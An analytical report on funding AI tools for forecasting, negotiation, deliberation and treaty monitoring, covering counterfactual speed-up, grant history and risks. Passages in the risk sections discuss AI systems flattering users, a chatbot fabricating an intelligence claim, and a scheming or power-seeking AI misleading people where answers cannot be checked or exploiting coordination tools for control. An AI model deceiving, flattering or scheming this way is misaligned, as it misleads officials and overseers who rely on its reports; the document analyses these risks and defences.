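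**Teams inside AI companies** would work close to the people whose decisions matter most and could use unreleased models. Finnveden's main worry in 2024 was that the technology might not yet be good enough to help, but this is less of a concern now that bots match superforecasters on short-term questions. An outside group could also consult the companies closely, so that the companies could take over the work if outsiders fell behind. There is no public evidence yet that an in-house team has changed a decision about releasing or training a model.

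### Relying on a tool too early

An AI tool can influence government action before anybody has established when to believe it. In September 2026 CNN reported that the US military had circulated an intelligence report saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was secretly carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst had used a chatbot, not a specialised forecasting tool, to combine public information with secret intercepts, and the chatbot had made up the claim. Aircraft were already on their way when officials looked more closely and called off the mission to board the ship. *How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'* (Greenbaum, 2026) summarises CNN's report and adds that different parts of the government use different tools, with no common standard for checking what they produce.

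Sellers may encourage such mistakes. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) raises the question of whether a supplier exaggerated its ability to predict world events. The allegation has not been established, but a buyer without independent test results would struggle to tell whether a supplier was exaggerating.

Forethought recommends tracking and publishing where these systems do well and where they do badly, and having the tools warn users when a question falls in a weak area. An overall score can hide such areas. A tool that gets 900 of 1,000 questions right (90%) could have got 874 of 950 routine questions right (92%) but only 26 of 50 on arms control (52%), little better than tossing a coin. An official who saw only the overall score would trust the tool far too much on a treaty. With only 50 questions, the arms control score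 has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, but the 40-point gap is large enough to show that arms control is a weak area.

The record would have to come from somebody other than the seller, and it should include failures in real use as well as test scores. This is harder in intelligence work, because a public list of a tool's weaknesses would help anyone trying to fool it. Governments could publish results for ordinary subjects and share the sensitive ones only with cleared users and overseers. Even a good record can't cover events unlike any the tool has faced. Brenner (2026) argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that limited data and the way AI reasons will leave intelligence agencies open to surprise however capable the models become. Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official who spoke alongside Tetlock, wants predictive tools to take her "up to the point of decision"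 and a person to be responsible from there.

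## Whether the tools would arrive as soon without a push

Paying for a useful tool achieves little if somebody else was about to build it. The benefit depends on the counterfactual speed-up, meaning how much earlier the tool arrives than it would have without the effort. 80,000 Hours accepts that companies may build some AI decision-making tools anyway, and Forethought sets out most of the sceptical case in its own appendices. The case has four parts:

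- Companies already look for products that people will pay for, so they will build many of the best tools without help.
- A charity that builds a tool may put off a company that was going to build it, so the charity's work replaces commercial work instead of adding to it.
- A better general model may do the job without specialised software. Deep learning did this to earlier generations of translation software.
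- AI is automating software development, so a tool that takes a team a year to build now may later take an AI agent an afternoon.

Companies build the tools that sell, and AI will soon make the others cheap enough for a volunteer to build, so a funder has little to do. A funder who waits gets the same tools slightly later and keeps the money.

### The earlier of two dates

Suppose a charity can finish a tool in month 6. A company would have built it in month 14, but a new general model will make it easy to build in month 10. The charity gains 4 months, not 8, because people would have had the tool from month 10 in any case. As a formula,

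months gained = min(*C*, *M*) − *T*,

where *T* is the month in which the charity finishes, *C* is the month in which a company would have built the tool, and *M* is the month in which a new model makes it easy. If the tool costs $500,000, each month gained costs $125,000, twice as much as the company's date alone would suggest. If the project slips by four months, it gains nothing.

Uncertainty about the dates can shrink the gain further, because the charity's lead ends when either the company's tool or the new model arrives. Say the company is equally likely to build the tool in month 8 or month 20, and the new model is equally likely to arrive in month 7 or month 13. The average dates are still months 14 and 10, but the earlier of the two arrivals now comes in month 8.75 on average, so the expected gain drops from 4 months to 2.75.

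People are also bad at predicting these dates. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues contrasted two recent predictions of when AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said 1 to 2. A funder who believed Silver could have hoped that a specialised AI forecaster would stay ahead of general models for a decade.

The formula leaves out displacement, which can cancel the gain. Suppose no new model comes out that would help. A charity offers a free tool from month 6 until its grant runs out in month 12. A company that would have launched its own version in month 14 doesn't want to compete with a free product, so it waits until month 20. People gain the tool for six months, then lose six months of access they would otherwise have had. If the danger is growing, the lost months matter more than the extra ones because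 they come later.

Forethought replies that the market may take a year or two to adjust, which is a long time when AI is changing quickly. It gives no data on how often charitable software deters companies.

### When a short lead is still worth having

A brief lead can be valuable if it falls at a decisive time, but that time is hard to predict. If a crucial decision is equally likely to come in any month of the next three years, a lead that lasts from month 6 to month 10 has a 4/36 chance of covering it, or 11%. If a team instead rebuilds its tool around each new model and always stays four months ahead of what general models can do, it has the lead whenever the decision comes. But somebody has to fund the team for all three years, so the benefit should be compared with the annual cost.

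Early work can also compound. 80,000 Hours argues that even a project that others overtake may attract investment or produce knowledge, which speeds up the next tool and in turn the one after it. Forethought expects market forces to weaken this effect, because a tool's development tends to return to its earlier course once the push ends. The case for compounding is stronger for benchmarks and data than for finished products. A company can use a free benchmark to improve its forecasting tool and show customers that it works, whereas a free forecasting tool would compete with the company's own.

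A third reply is that some tools have no paying customers. 80,000 Hours expects traders to pay for forecasts about markets, but sees much less commercial pressure to predict other things or to help people reason about ethics. A lack of paying customers increases the gain from a push only if general models will not provide the same thing as they improve. In the example above, removing the company changes nothing, because the new model still ends the lead in month 10.

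*Request for Proposals*, from the large charitable funder Coefficient Giving, tries to identify where that is the case. It predicts that AI companies will reduce obvious errors, such as invented court cases, because those errors hurt sales. Subtler biases may not hurt sales. Mild sycophancy, where a model agrees with or flatters its user, can even make customers happier, which gives companies a commercial reason not to fix it. A stronger model trained to please people could also be better at flattery, in which case neither of the two dates would ever arrive.

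The last reply is that some inputs cannot be sped up later. People have to make the judgements that a tool learns from, users need time to see whether it works, and governments have to consent to inspections. These delays do not necessarily lengthen the lead gained by starting early. Suppose officials want to see 12 months of results before they trust a tool. If the charity's tool starts its record in month 6, they trust it in month 18. If nobody starts until the new model arrives in month 10, they trust it in month 22, so the gain is still 4 months.

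A push saves more time when the slow work can begin before the tool exists. Suppose a tool needs 12 months of expert judgements as training data, and nobody else would start collecting them until month 10. A charity that starts now will have the data in month 12 instead of month 22, and by month 12 the new model will have made the software easy to write. The tool then arrives 10 months sooner, even though the charity wrote none of the software. This is the most convincing of the four replies, although it assumes that the early data will still suit the later tool. Trust may carry over less well than data, because officials who have watched one model for a year might want to start again when the developer replaces it.

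### Who built and paid for AI forecasting

Forecasting is a good test of these arguments because researchers measured its accuracy from 2024 onwards and many of the grants are public.

Companies built most of the leading systems. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced likely parity in July 2026, the systems it singled out in its main table came from xAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Cassi AI. Three entries from another developer, Torchcast, led a preliminary table that ranks newer systems on dataset questions only. Start-ups such as Mantic and Preseen did well in the Metaculus contests, alongside many hobbyists.

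These developers relied heavily on general models that AI companies had made for other purposes. Mantic's team writes in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post for Thinking Machines, that as far as the team knew, nobody had specifically trained Gemini 3, GPT-5 or the other models behind the most successful forecasters to forecast.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the choice of model was the main difference between bots in the first four Metaculus contests, from July 2024 to June 2025, and that simple bots using leading models finished in the top five. Differences in scaffolding became noticeable only in autumn 2025, when 34 of the 39 developers who answered a survey were using a leading model.

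ForecastBench gives a rough idea of how much general AI progress alone has improved forecasting. By Bastani and colleagues' figures, GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a Brier score of 0.131. GPT-4.5, released less than two years later, closed 60% of the gap between that score and the superforecasters' with simple prompts and no access to news, though part of its score came from repeating market prices. This supports the sceptics' claim about overtaking, since AI companies would have made these models regardless of any interest in forecasting.

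Much of the early money for measuring and improving AI forecasts came from one charitable funder, Open Philanthropy, which gets much of its funding from the foundation Good Ventures and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Good Ventures' *FutureSearch* lists a $606,600 grant in March 2024 for a benchmark of how well language models forecast geopolitical events. Open Philanthropy's *Mantic — AI Forecasting Research* describes a $610,000 grant six months later for research on improving models' forecasts and applying them to AI governance. The funder also gave $532,400 for contests between models and people (Open Philanthropy, *Metaculus forecasting tournaments*) and $100,000 for a forecasting benchmark (Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Research Institute forecasting benchmark*).

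These four grants come to about $1.85 million. *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, also credits Open Philanthropy with funding the work and three years of upkeep. Larger grants supported forecasting in general, including work on human forecasts. They include $10.08 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute (mentioned in Open Philanthropy's *Sage software tools for forecasting*) and $2.75 million for the Metaculus website (described in Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus platform development 2024*).

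Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) reported in August 2025 that Mantic had then raised $4 million from commercial investors, including DRW, whose main business is trading. One of Mantic's founders was a former Google DeepMind researcher. A Russian-language article by an AI writer, Eclibra's *Mantic обошла 676 суперпрогнозистов. Что это значит для прогнозов на 10 лет* (2026), says that Mantic raised another $25 million in September 2026 after beating all 676 human entrants in the summer Metaculus Cup. The source warrants some caution, but if the figure is right, the second round was about 40 times Mantic's charitable grant.

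Investors announced their first $4 million eleven months after the grant. The grant may have kept the team going until it had something to show them, or investors may have been ready to back a former DeepMind researcher in 2024 anyway. The timing is consistent with both explanations, and with Forethought's guess that markets take a year or two to respond.

The role of trading profits is harder to establish. Two founders told Alexander about very large returns, which would give any start-up income and a reason to improve. Yet Eclibra reports that the models still do worse than the consensus on heavily traded prediction markets. The prospect of profit clearly attracted investors, whether or not most systems have made money.

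Commercial demand is also spreading beyond simple yes-or-no questions. For Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026), Mantic made 100,000 forecasts about the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. For each of 50 political and economic scenarios, it forecast every firm's 2027 revenue and earnings if the scenario happens and if it does not. Governments need conditional forecasts like these, so the market may supply the method, though a company that sells to investors has less reason to test it on arms control.

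Mantic used a small model it had trained for the task. On 200 test questions, the model was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting and cost one fifteenth as much. If the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, general models would eliminate that price advantage in about 14 months.

### Did parity come earlier than expected?

If charitable money had greatly sped up progress in forecasting, accuracy might have improved faster than the earlier trend. Bastani and colleagues published their projections in October 2025, and the table compares them with what happened.

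| ForecastBench questions | Projected date of parity | Range | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset questions | June 2026 | November 2025 to April 2027 | AI systems matched superforecasters in May 2026 |
| Market questions | March 2026 | March 2025 to December 2028 | An AI system first ranked above superforecasters in July 2026 |
| All questions | November 2026 | December 2025 to January 2028 | Several systems were statistically tied with superforecasters by July 2026 |

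One result came a month early, one about four months late and one about four months early. The overall result was less early than it looks, because two sides can be statistically tied while a small gap remains between them. By October 2026, close to the projected date for a true tie, Harford's figures for the two sides were a tenth of a point apart. ForecastBench therefore shows no clear break from the trend.

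In the Metaculus contests, by contrast, the bots' results got worse in early 2025 and then improved sharply by spring 2026. But each of the four earlier scores has a margin of error of about nine to eleven points, so there is no clear earlier trend to compare the improvement with.

These comparisons cannot rule out a useful speed-up. The range for all questions is 25 months wide, so they would not detect a push that gained six months. The later part of the trend also came after some of the grants, so it may already include part of their effect. The projection used general models with simple prompts, while the systems that reached parity had search tools and elaborate scaffolding, so specialised work could have gained several months without showing up as a break in the trend.

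The lead of specialised systems over general models gives a better estimate of how much time a push gains. In November 2026 Alexander put that lead at about six months, which is roughly the time gained by all the specialised work, including that of start-ups, AI companies and hobbyists. If charitable grants deserve credit for, say, a third of it, they brought parity forward by about two months. Metaculus' figures suggest a lead of up to a year, which would raise the grants' share to as much as four months. Even a charity responsible for all the specialised work would have gained no more than a year.

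This limit assumes that the grants did not also improve the general models. The grants may have done so if ForecastBench encouraged xAI and Google DeepMind to work on forecasting. Both companies entered the benchmark, which shows that they value the result, but they might have trained their models to forecast without it.

Charitable funding probably did more to inform people about these tools than to make the tools accurate sooner. Start-ups have little reason to pay for a fair public contest that they might lose. Without ForecastBench and the Metaculus contests, similar AI forecasters might still exist today, but a government choosing one would have to rely on sellers' own tests and stories of trading profits.

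Coefficient Giving wrote in its request for proposals that leading general models might match superforecasters before 2030 without specialised training or design. It still planned to give $8 million to $10 million, because it also wanted forecasts to become more relevant to decisions. It closed the request in February 2026 and shut its Forecasting Fund on 30 March, about three months before the announcement of likely parity. The funder still makes some forecasting grants from other budgets, and earlier grants had already paid for much of the testing, so the closures do not show that progress no longer needed charity.

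### Tools with weaker markets

If customers and investors drive progress, tools without them should lag behind forecasting. The table compares five tools at the end of 2026.

| Tool | Who has a reason to pay | How far it has got | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Traders and other businesses | About as accurate as superforecasters on short-term questions | Long-term forecasts are hard to check |
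| Negotiation of business contracts | Businesses | In commercial use since at least 2022 | Little evidence that it does better than people |
| Notes on social media posts | The platform | One AI system writes about half of the notes that X shows | Raters on opposing sides have to agree |
| Deliberation across a whole society | Governments, now and then | Experiments with small groups and a virtual assembly of 200 people | People have limited time to take part |
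| Monitoring of an AI treaty | Governments, once they want a treaty | A design, and some of the hardware | Secure chips, complete records and the consent of both sides |

Tools for deliberation and coordination have lagged, at least in use and in evidence that they work. This fits the claim that weak markets hold tools back. Forethought's view that many useful epistemic tools were possible by 2026 but unbuilt also fits, though it is the informed opinion of people who want such tools, not a survey of what developers have tried.

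Deliberation is the more informative of the two cases because weak models do not explain the delay. Google DeepMind had a working AI mediator in 2024, built on a model that was already old, but nobody has shown that one works for a whole country. Governments already hold large online consultations where someone could test one. Nobody has run that trial, which would be expensive and would benefit the public more than the organisation paying for it. Even with funding, citizens would be willing to give only a limited amount of time.

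Companies sometimes build these tools even when the market for them is weak. Google DeepMind built its AI mediator without an obvious paying customer, and X let AI write Community Notes because it wanted better notes. A funder who considers only whether a tool would sell could therefore duplicate work that a rich company is about to do for other reasons.

Treaty monitoring has no customer yet, but it would probably lag behind forecasting even if it had one. AI forecasting needs a model, a search tool and questions whose answers can be checked. Treaty monitoring also needs hardware that two rival governments both trust, which a general-purpose model can't provide. The slow progress of treaty monitoring is therefore weak evidence that a lack of customers delays these tools.

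For the same reason, an early start could gain much more time. Suppose the hardware takes three years to design and test, and governments would not begin until treaty talks start in month 24. The monitor would be ready in month 60. A funder who starts now could have it ready in month 36, 24 months sooner. AI may shorten the design work, but the governments' own experts would still want time to look for hidden flaws. The larger risk is that governments never use the monitor. If the chance that they use it is one in ten, the expected gain is 2.4 months, less than in the example of the tool that a new model overtakes in month 10.

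## Ways the strategy could increase risk

Work to speed up these tools might make dangerous AI arrive sooner, and the finished tools might help the wrong people, mislead their users or keep better tools from being adopted. Proponents raise all of these risks, and their answers are much better for some tools than for others.

### Speeding up AI in general

A project to speed up a useful AI tool could also make dangerous AI arrive sooner, by creating hype or by developing a method that other developers copy. Forethought would weigh the lost preparation time against the benefit of having the tool earlier.

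In an earlier example, getting a tool three months sooner lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points. Suppose each month of lost preparation raises it by 0.1 points. The project then breaks even when it brings dangerous AI forward by

0.3 / 0.1 = 3 months.

This favors the project because it assumes that the tool still removes three months of exposure. If the danger starts a month sooner, the tool removes only two months, and its benefit drops to 0.2 points. With this correction, the project adds as much risk as it removes (0.15 points) if it makes the danger start 1.5 months sooner. If the tool removes 5% of the danger instead of 20%, the two are equal at about 18 days.

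Nobody has measured how much a month of preparation reduces risk, but Gan's scenario allows a rough estimate. In that scenario, a 12-month pause at the start cuts risk by 60 points, an average of 5 points a month, while getting a tool in month 15 instead of month 18 cuts it by about 6 points. Losing about 1.2 months of preparation would therefore cancel the benefit of the earlier tool. An ordinary month of preparation probably reduces risk less than a month of Gan's pause, which moves computing power into safety research, so the real break-even point would be somewhat higher.

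Hype alone is unlikely to bring dangerous AI capabilities forward by much. Suppose companies spend $400 billion a year on AI and a negotiation project adds $40 million, or 0.01%. If progress sped up in proportion, AI that was due in two years would arrive about two hours sooner. Even if the project also attracted a hundred times its own budget from investors, that AI would arrive only about a week sooner.

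A new method could matter more, since other developers can copy it for almost nothing. To bring a dangerous capability forward from month 24 to month 21, the method would have to speed up AI progress by 14% throughout. Few applications could do that, but a general improvement in how AI reasons might.

Making AI more reliable could speed up dangerous abilities as much as helpful ones. In *Anti slop interventions*, Abram Demski suggests that safety researchers work on making AI less prone to "slop", meaning output that looks convincing but is wrong. A commenter defending the idea imagined work that speeds up helpful abilities by three days and dangerous ones by one. Steven Byrnes replied that the ratio is one to one. He thinks the main obstacle to dangerous AI is its inability to understand complicated subjects correctly, and a less sloppy AI would need that same ability. If he is right, safety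 researchers who want better AI assistants "could all just hibernate for six months" and be no worse off.

Both ratios are guesses, but the choice between them determines whether speeding up the tool helps or does harm. On the figures above, a three-month gain at three to one brings the danger one month closer and leaves a net benefit of 0.1 points. At one to one, the danger comes three months sooner, so the tool removes no exposure and the lost preparation produces a net loss of 0.3 points.

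Demski accepts that such work would probably speed up AI, but thinks that comparing two speeds ignores how many mistakes people make along the way. He compares AI developers to a reckless teenager running near a cliff, and the work to magic shoes that make the teenager faster but also quicker to react and a little wiser. He finds the choice difficult. Another commenter favors doing the work, because "time is very precious" and people who want to race ahead can already find plenty of reasons for confidence. A reader of Forethought's 2026 article on epistemic tools repeated Byrnes' objection, but doubted that the trade-off has to be as bad as one to one.

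Byrnes' argument is a strong objection to work on general reasoning, but a weak one to most applications. Building a negotiation platform, including its interviews, rules and search for deals, doesn't change the underlying model. Training an agent to win negotiations is riskier, because it rewards persuasion and strategy. 80,000 Hours considers fact-checking much safer than tools that rely on those abilities.

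Some forecasting work could also make AIs better at planning, because choosing between actions requires predicting what each would lead to. Governments want these conditional forecasts most, and AI is still relatively bad at them. Scaffolding that searches the news and averages several estimates probably adds little to an AI's ability to plan, but a published method for training models to make accurate conditional forecasts could add a lot. A funder could reasonably dismiss this objection for negotiation platforms and for most forecasting work so far, but should take it seriously before paying for that kind of training.

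### Effort taken from slowing AI down

Work on these tools also uses people and money that could have gone elsewhere. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the people working on existential risk should make such tools a focus. One reader thought 5% was closer to the right share. At 30%, many people would have to drop other work, possibly including attempts to slow AI down.

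In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace argues that people who expect AI to destroy the world should think harder about not building it, and disputes the many reasons they give for dismissing the idea. Her examples of slowing down include moving people and funding away from very large models, and halting some kinds of work until developers are very confident that they are safe. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives the basic reason for slowing down in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Making AI safe takes time, and developers who don't have enough of it at one stage may lose control of AI at the next.

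How harmful the diversion is depends on each effort's chance of success. In Gan's scenario, getting a tool three months sooner near the end is worth 6 points, and a 12-month pause is worth 60. A team with an even chance of speeding up the tool can therefore expect to save 3 points. The same people would do better to campaign for the pause if that raised its chance by more than 5 percentage points, since 5% of 60 is also 3. A few engineers would probably struggle to make a global pause that much more likely, but a large funder with good political contacts might manage it.

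Few people in this dispute want only one of the two. Carlsmith also considers automated safety research very important. A co-author of Forethought's 2026 article wrote in reply to a critic that slower AI development, including a global pause, would probably help with the risks the article describes. The co-author doubts that a very long pause would make those risks very low, because a society's ability to work out the truth can worsen as well as improve over decades.

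### Tools that serve bad ends

Software that helps two AI companies agree on a safety standard could also help them fix prices. Forethought warns that coordination tools, especially confidential ones, could help companies collude against everyone else or help a small group plan a coup.

Networking software could remove an accidental safeguard against coups, which is that plotters have to approach people who might report them. If a plot needs ten officers and each has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Software that introduces people only when they already want the same thing would remove much of the risk of being reported. It would do the same for dissidents, and Forethought points out that tyrants have long tried to stop people from finding one another.

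In an essay that 80,000 Hours quotes, Buterin argues that a step towards more coordination is not necessarily an improvement, even though everyone coordinating with everyone is much better than "every man for himself". A few sellers can use a new tool to fix prices long before thousands of buyers can organise against them. Tools that make promises more credible also make threats more credible, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry about a race to extort others.

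Better foresight could also go mainly to the rich. A reader of Forethought's newsletter expects the best AI to remain far more expensive than what most people use, and expects those who can afford it to take resources from those who can't and use them to buy still better AI. In Anthropic's market, the stronger agents did get better prices, and the people with weaker ones didn't notice. But in forecasting, Mantic's small model was about as accurate as a leading model that cost fifteen times as much, so money currently buys more forecasts rather than much better ones. That could change if companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

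Proponents answer these worries partly by being selective about which tools to speed up. Forethought applies the defensive acceleration of Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) to coordination, under the name "defense-favoured" technology. It wants to speed up only the coordination tools that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. Its safest examples are facilitation that everyone can see and "charter tech", software that looks for weaknesses in an organisation's rules. Even charter tech has to be widely available, because someone planning a takeover could search for the same weaknesses.

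80,000 Hours adds that truly malicious people are not that common. It thinks most harmful decisions come from misunderstandings, poor predictions and failures to find a better deal, all of which the tools should reduce. This may well be true, but the total harm also depends on how much damage each malicious user can do. If a tool lets 99 well-meaning users each prevent one unit of harm but lets one malicious user cause more than 99 units, it does more harm than good. This is hard to imagine with a fact-checker, but easier with software that helps people plan in secret.

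The other common answer is wide access, which works well when the danger is that only one group has the tool. Finnveden, writing for Forethought, thinks it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get powerful epistemic tools at about the same time, so that they can check one another. Wide access helps much less against collusion, because the people colluding have the tools too.

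Forethought also expects somebody to build coordination tools eventually, probably with less thought for the dangers. That is a good reason to influence how the tools work, but a weaker reason to speed them up, because tools that arrive earlier can also be misused earlier.

Developers could build tools that protect confidential data but do not hide who has agreed to what, and this distinction might help a funder choose what to support. Such tools could serve a treaty monitor, which has to keep each government's records secret, because the governments can publish the treaty and the questions that the monitor answers. They would not suit a cartel, which has to hide the agreement itself. This limit would rule out some legitimate uses, such as private merger talks, and would not stop criminals from building their own software, but it would keep a charity from supplying them.

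The user with bad intentions could also be an AI. A reader of Forethought's coordination designs pointed out that AI systems that negotiate, settle disputes and hold people's secrets would give a misaligned or manipulated AI a powerful means of control. One of the designers replied that many of the tools could run on models not much stronger than today's, which are probably too weak to scheme effectively. Developers could also run an older model alongside a newer one and investigate any differences. This comparison is a sensible precaution as long as the older model can do the job, but it would not catch a flaw that both models share.

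Forethought says that it is an open question which coordination tools, if any, are robustly good, and that it has seen no convincing analysis. Even proponents therefore have no firm basis for assuming that getting confidential coordination tools earlier is better.

### Tools that mislead without anyone noticing

Epistemic misalignment can happen without bad intentions. Developers who cannot measure whether a tool's answers are true may instead train it to give answers that satisfy people. More powerful training makes the tool better at this, and users have no way to tell when a satisfying answer is false.

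Forethought gives the example of decisions about digital minds. People who followed bad philosophical advice might hand over the universe to AI systems that are not conscious, or mistreat ones that are. Later events would not reveal either mistake the way they reveal a bad forecast. A misaligned, power-seeking AI could also exploit this by misleading people only where they can't check its answers.

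Demski described asking models for new mathematical proofs and getting arguments that assumed what they were supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model to fool him for a while, and OpenAI's o1 fooled him for longer. Models have become far better at mathematics since then, helped by software that can check every step of a formal proof. Philosophy and strategy have no such software, so convincing mistakes could last longer in those fields.

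Demski watched a software developer try an AI tool that builds whole applications. The developer called it magic after a few simple examples, then lost interest over the next few hours as harder ones failed. Demski expects that as tools get better at impressing people, disappointment will take months or years to set in instead of hours. By then, a government could have acted on a tool's advice.

Using one AI to judge another could amplify a bias toward pleasing answers over true ones. Suppose this bias is 1 percentage point in the first judge, and developers train each new judge on the previous one's verdicts. If each round increases the bias by 50%, it reaches 58 points after ten rounds, but if each round halves the bias, it almost disappears. Developers would need an independent standard to tell which was happening, because each change could look small if they compared each judge only with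 the one before it.

People may also get worse at checking AI's answers. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that handing mental work to AI can keep people from learning skills and erode the ones they have, though the risk depends on how they use it. An official who always asks for a finished answer could lose the ability to spot a bad one. A tool that required the official to give an estimate first might avoid this.

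The problem is least serious for short-term forecasting, where developers can use outcomes to correct the tool. For longer forecasts, Finnveden's test, in which a forecaster deliberately misleads the people it advises, would give some warning. If they don't notice, he would assume that a scheming AI could fool them too, perhaps even about short-term events when the stakes are unusually high. Developers can also reward a tool for answering "I don't know", which Demski considers much better than producing convincing nonsense.

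None of this solves the problem of questions whose answers nobody can check. Wei Dai, commenting on Forethought's article, argues that real confidence would require solving "metaphilosophy", or understanding what makes philosophical reasoning good. One of the authors replied that they are aiming for partial measures that might work with some luck. Dai then asked whether the article might mislead AI company leaders into pushing ahead, or lead voters to think "this doesn't seem so hard, the AI companies can probably handle this". The author answered that nobody reads an article on a few climate policies as a promise to solve climate change. Dai responded that most readers already know how big the climate problem is, but not how big this one is. Dai has the better argument, and the article could easily have included a sentence or two about the remaining risk.

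Whether speeding up AI tools increases risk depends on which work people speed up. A commenter on another Forethought article, *AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly*, counts manipulating people among the skills that AI is learning fast because feedback is quick and easy to get. If so, waiting is also risky, because persuasive AI will arrive without any push. But releasing an AI philosopher while AI is still weak at philosophy would only add to the persuasion. The work to speed up is on methods for telling good advice from bad, and Forethought worries that people may adopt tools for conceptual research before such methods exist.

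### Trust in the wrong tool

Trust lock-in begins when people trust a tool because many others use it, and that trust leads them to use it too. An AI adviser can strengthen this effect in a way an ordinary product cannot, because people may ask it which advisers to trust. Forethought says someone with an agenda could build a tool that only seems neutral. It thinks a more likely problem is a mediocre tool that becomes popular early, then praises itself and disparages its rivals because of its owner's commercial interests.

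People have already held beliefs that led them to avoid or dismiss criticism. *AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly* mentions cults that cut members off from critical friends and relatives, and Scientology, which treats psychiatrists' rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. It also gives the Scientific Revolution as a case where good methods helped people find better ones.

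There is little direct evidence about lock-in with AI tools. Jones and colleagues found that students who never learned the right answers gave in to an unreliable AI about as readily as to a reliable one, which would help a bad tool keep its users. In the forecasting contests, however, one of Preseen's successful bots had dropped to 40th place by the following season, so a leading tool can lose its position quickly where an independent organisation publishes scores. Lock-in is therefore more of a danger for tools that judge political claims than for forecasting tools.

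Proponents reasonably argue that hurrying need not make lock-in worse, because some tool will be first anyway, and if everyone who worries about lock-in holds back, that tool will come from someone who doesn't. Automation adds some urgency. Forethought argues that building a good misinformation tracker currently takes editorial judgement and expertise, which responsible groups tend to have more of, but that once AI does most of the work, anyone with enough computing power could build one.

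Rushing to release a tool before another company does helps only if the careful group's tool is still better than the company's. Suppose the group has a 60% chance of building a trustworthy tool if it takes its time, and the company has a 30% chance. The group should still try to be first if rushing lowers its chance to 45%, but if rushing lowers it to 25%, people would be better off with the company's tool. The group also has to remain trustworthy after it wins, when its owners may want to raise money or please a government.

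Adopting these tools early also means starting with weaker technology. This is a bigger problem if a law or contract ties users to a particular system than if they trust an organisation that can replace its model. A public body could limit the damage by reviewing its choice of system every year and making it easy to move records to another supplier.

### Audits and open designs

Forethought's main safeguard against trust lock-in is to let outsiders inspect how a tool works and measure what it does. People who disagree about which tool deserves trust can then check the findings. The prospect of inspection should also deter some people from building misleading tools.

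Some tests work even when nobody knows the right answer. Besides swapping the company named in a question, evaluators could check whether an AI contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, as Finnveden suggests. Where the answers are known, evaluators can test whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing it with the AI. If they do worse, the AI may be misleading them, even if each of its statements is true.

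The auditors need to be trustworthy too. Finnveden suggests having groups with different political loyalties check the same system, or train their own truth-seeking AIs and see whether these agree. Agreement would be good evidence that no party had rigged the result, but weaker evidence that the result was true, because the AIs could share mistakes. He also proposes a law against paying developers to make their AIs favour the payer, but warns that a ban on blatant falsehoods could be misused by whoever decides what counts as false.

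It may be hard to find a builder with both enough money and good incentives. As a compromise, Forethought suggests that smaller organisations with better incentives concentrate on public evaluation, which costs less than building tools and puts pressure on the companies that build them. But an evaluator that depends on those companies for access or funding would be less independent than it looked.

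Openness can also conflict with the other precautions. Publishing a training method helps critics find its faults but also lets every AI developer copy it, and a manipulator can study an open fact-checker to learn what it misses. Publishing test results and giving several independent auditors access to everything else would keep most of the benefit with less of the risk. Audits will still be better at exposing a tool that favours its owner than one that is unintentionally wrong about a question nobody can answer.

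## Which tools to fund, and how much

Charitable money does the most good where other funding is scarce. The public record for 2025 and 2026 shows one large programme for AI tools that improve decisions, from a fund that has since closed, and several small ones.

### Who has paid so far

Through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, the Future of Life Foundation (FLF) offered people $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks in the summer of 2025 working on pilot versions of epistemic and coordination tools. FLF is an incubator with a small research team, and one team member also supervises trainee researchers on the same subject, according to *Oliver Sourbut*, a profile from the research training programme MATS.

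One project from the fellowship became *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares how chatbots change people's views with how those views changed in Deliberative Polls, where ordinary citizens discuss policies in depth. It uses recent polls on subjects that have changed little since, so it leaves out many older proposals and includes some less important ones, such as proposals about how chatbots should behave. A reply to readers of Forethought's newsletter, apparently from FLF, says that several other projects continue, in several cases with FLF's support. It gives no numbers and says FLF was unsure whether to run more fellowships.

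Hackathons cost much less and seem to produce less that lasts. In 2025 the funding platform Manifund and Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, held one for about 40 people. Judges looked at nine projects, and three winners split $10,000. One winning tool searched scientific papers for errors serious enough to justify a retraction. When a reader tried it on a paper from December 2024, it treated that date as being in the future and, mainly for that reason, gave the paper a retraction score of 90%.

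The prediction market company Manifold hosts notes online from discussions at and after the event. The notes record doubts that hackathons lead to finished products. According to the notes, money was less of a problem than in other new fields, but the field lacked founders and projects ready to use it.

In the summer of 2026, FLF's *Lab leaks, black holes, and eggs* offered about $200,000 in prizes for ways of using AI to build collections of evidence that other people can check and extend. Entrants worked on three questions: where COVID-19 came from, whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. The judges also planned to consider other difficult cases, so that they would favour methods that work generally. FLF hoped to use the results in its own planning, where it thought good tools could redirect millions of dollars a year.

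Coefficient Giving's call for proposals was far larger than any of these, with a planned $8 million to $10 million. Thirty fellows on FLF's highest stipend would have cost $1.5 million. Coefficient Giving expected typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. In February 2026 it said it expected to fund fewer projects than it had announced.

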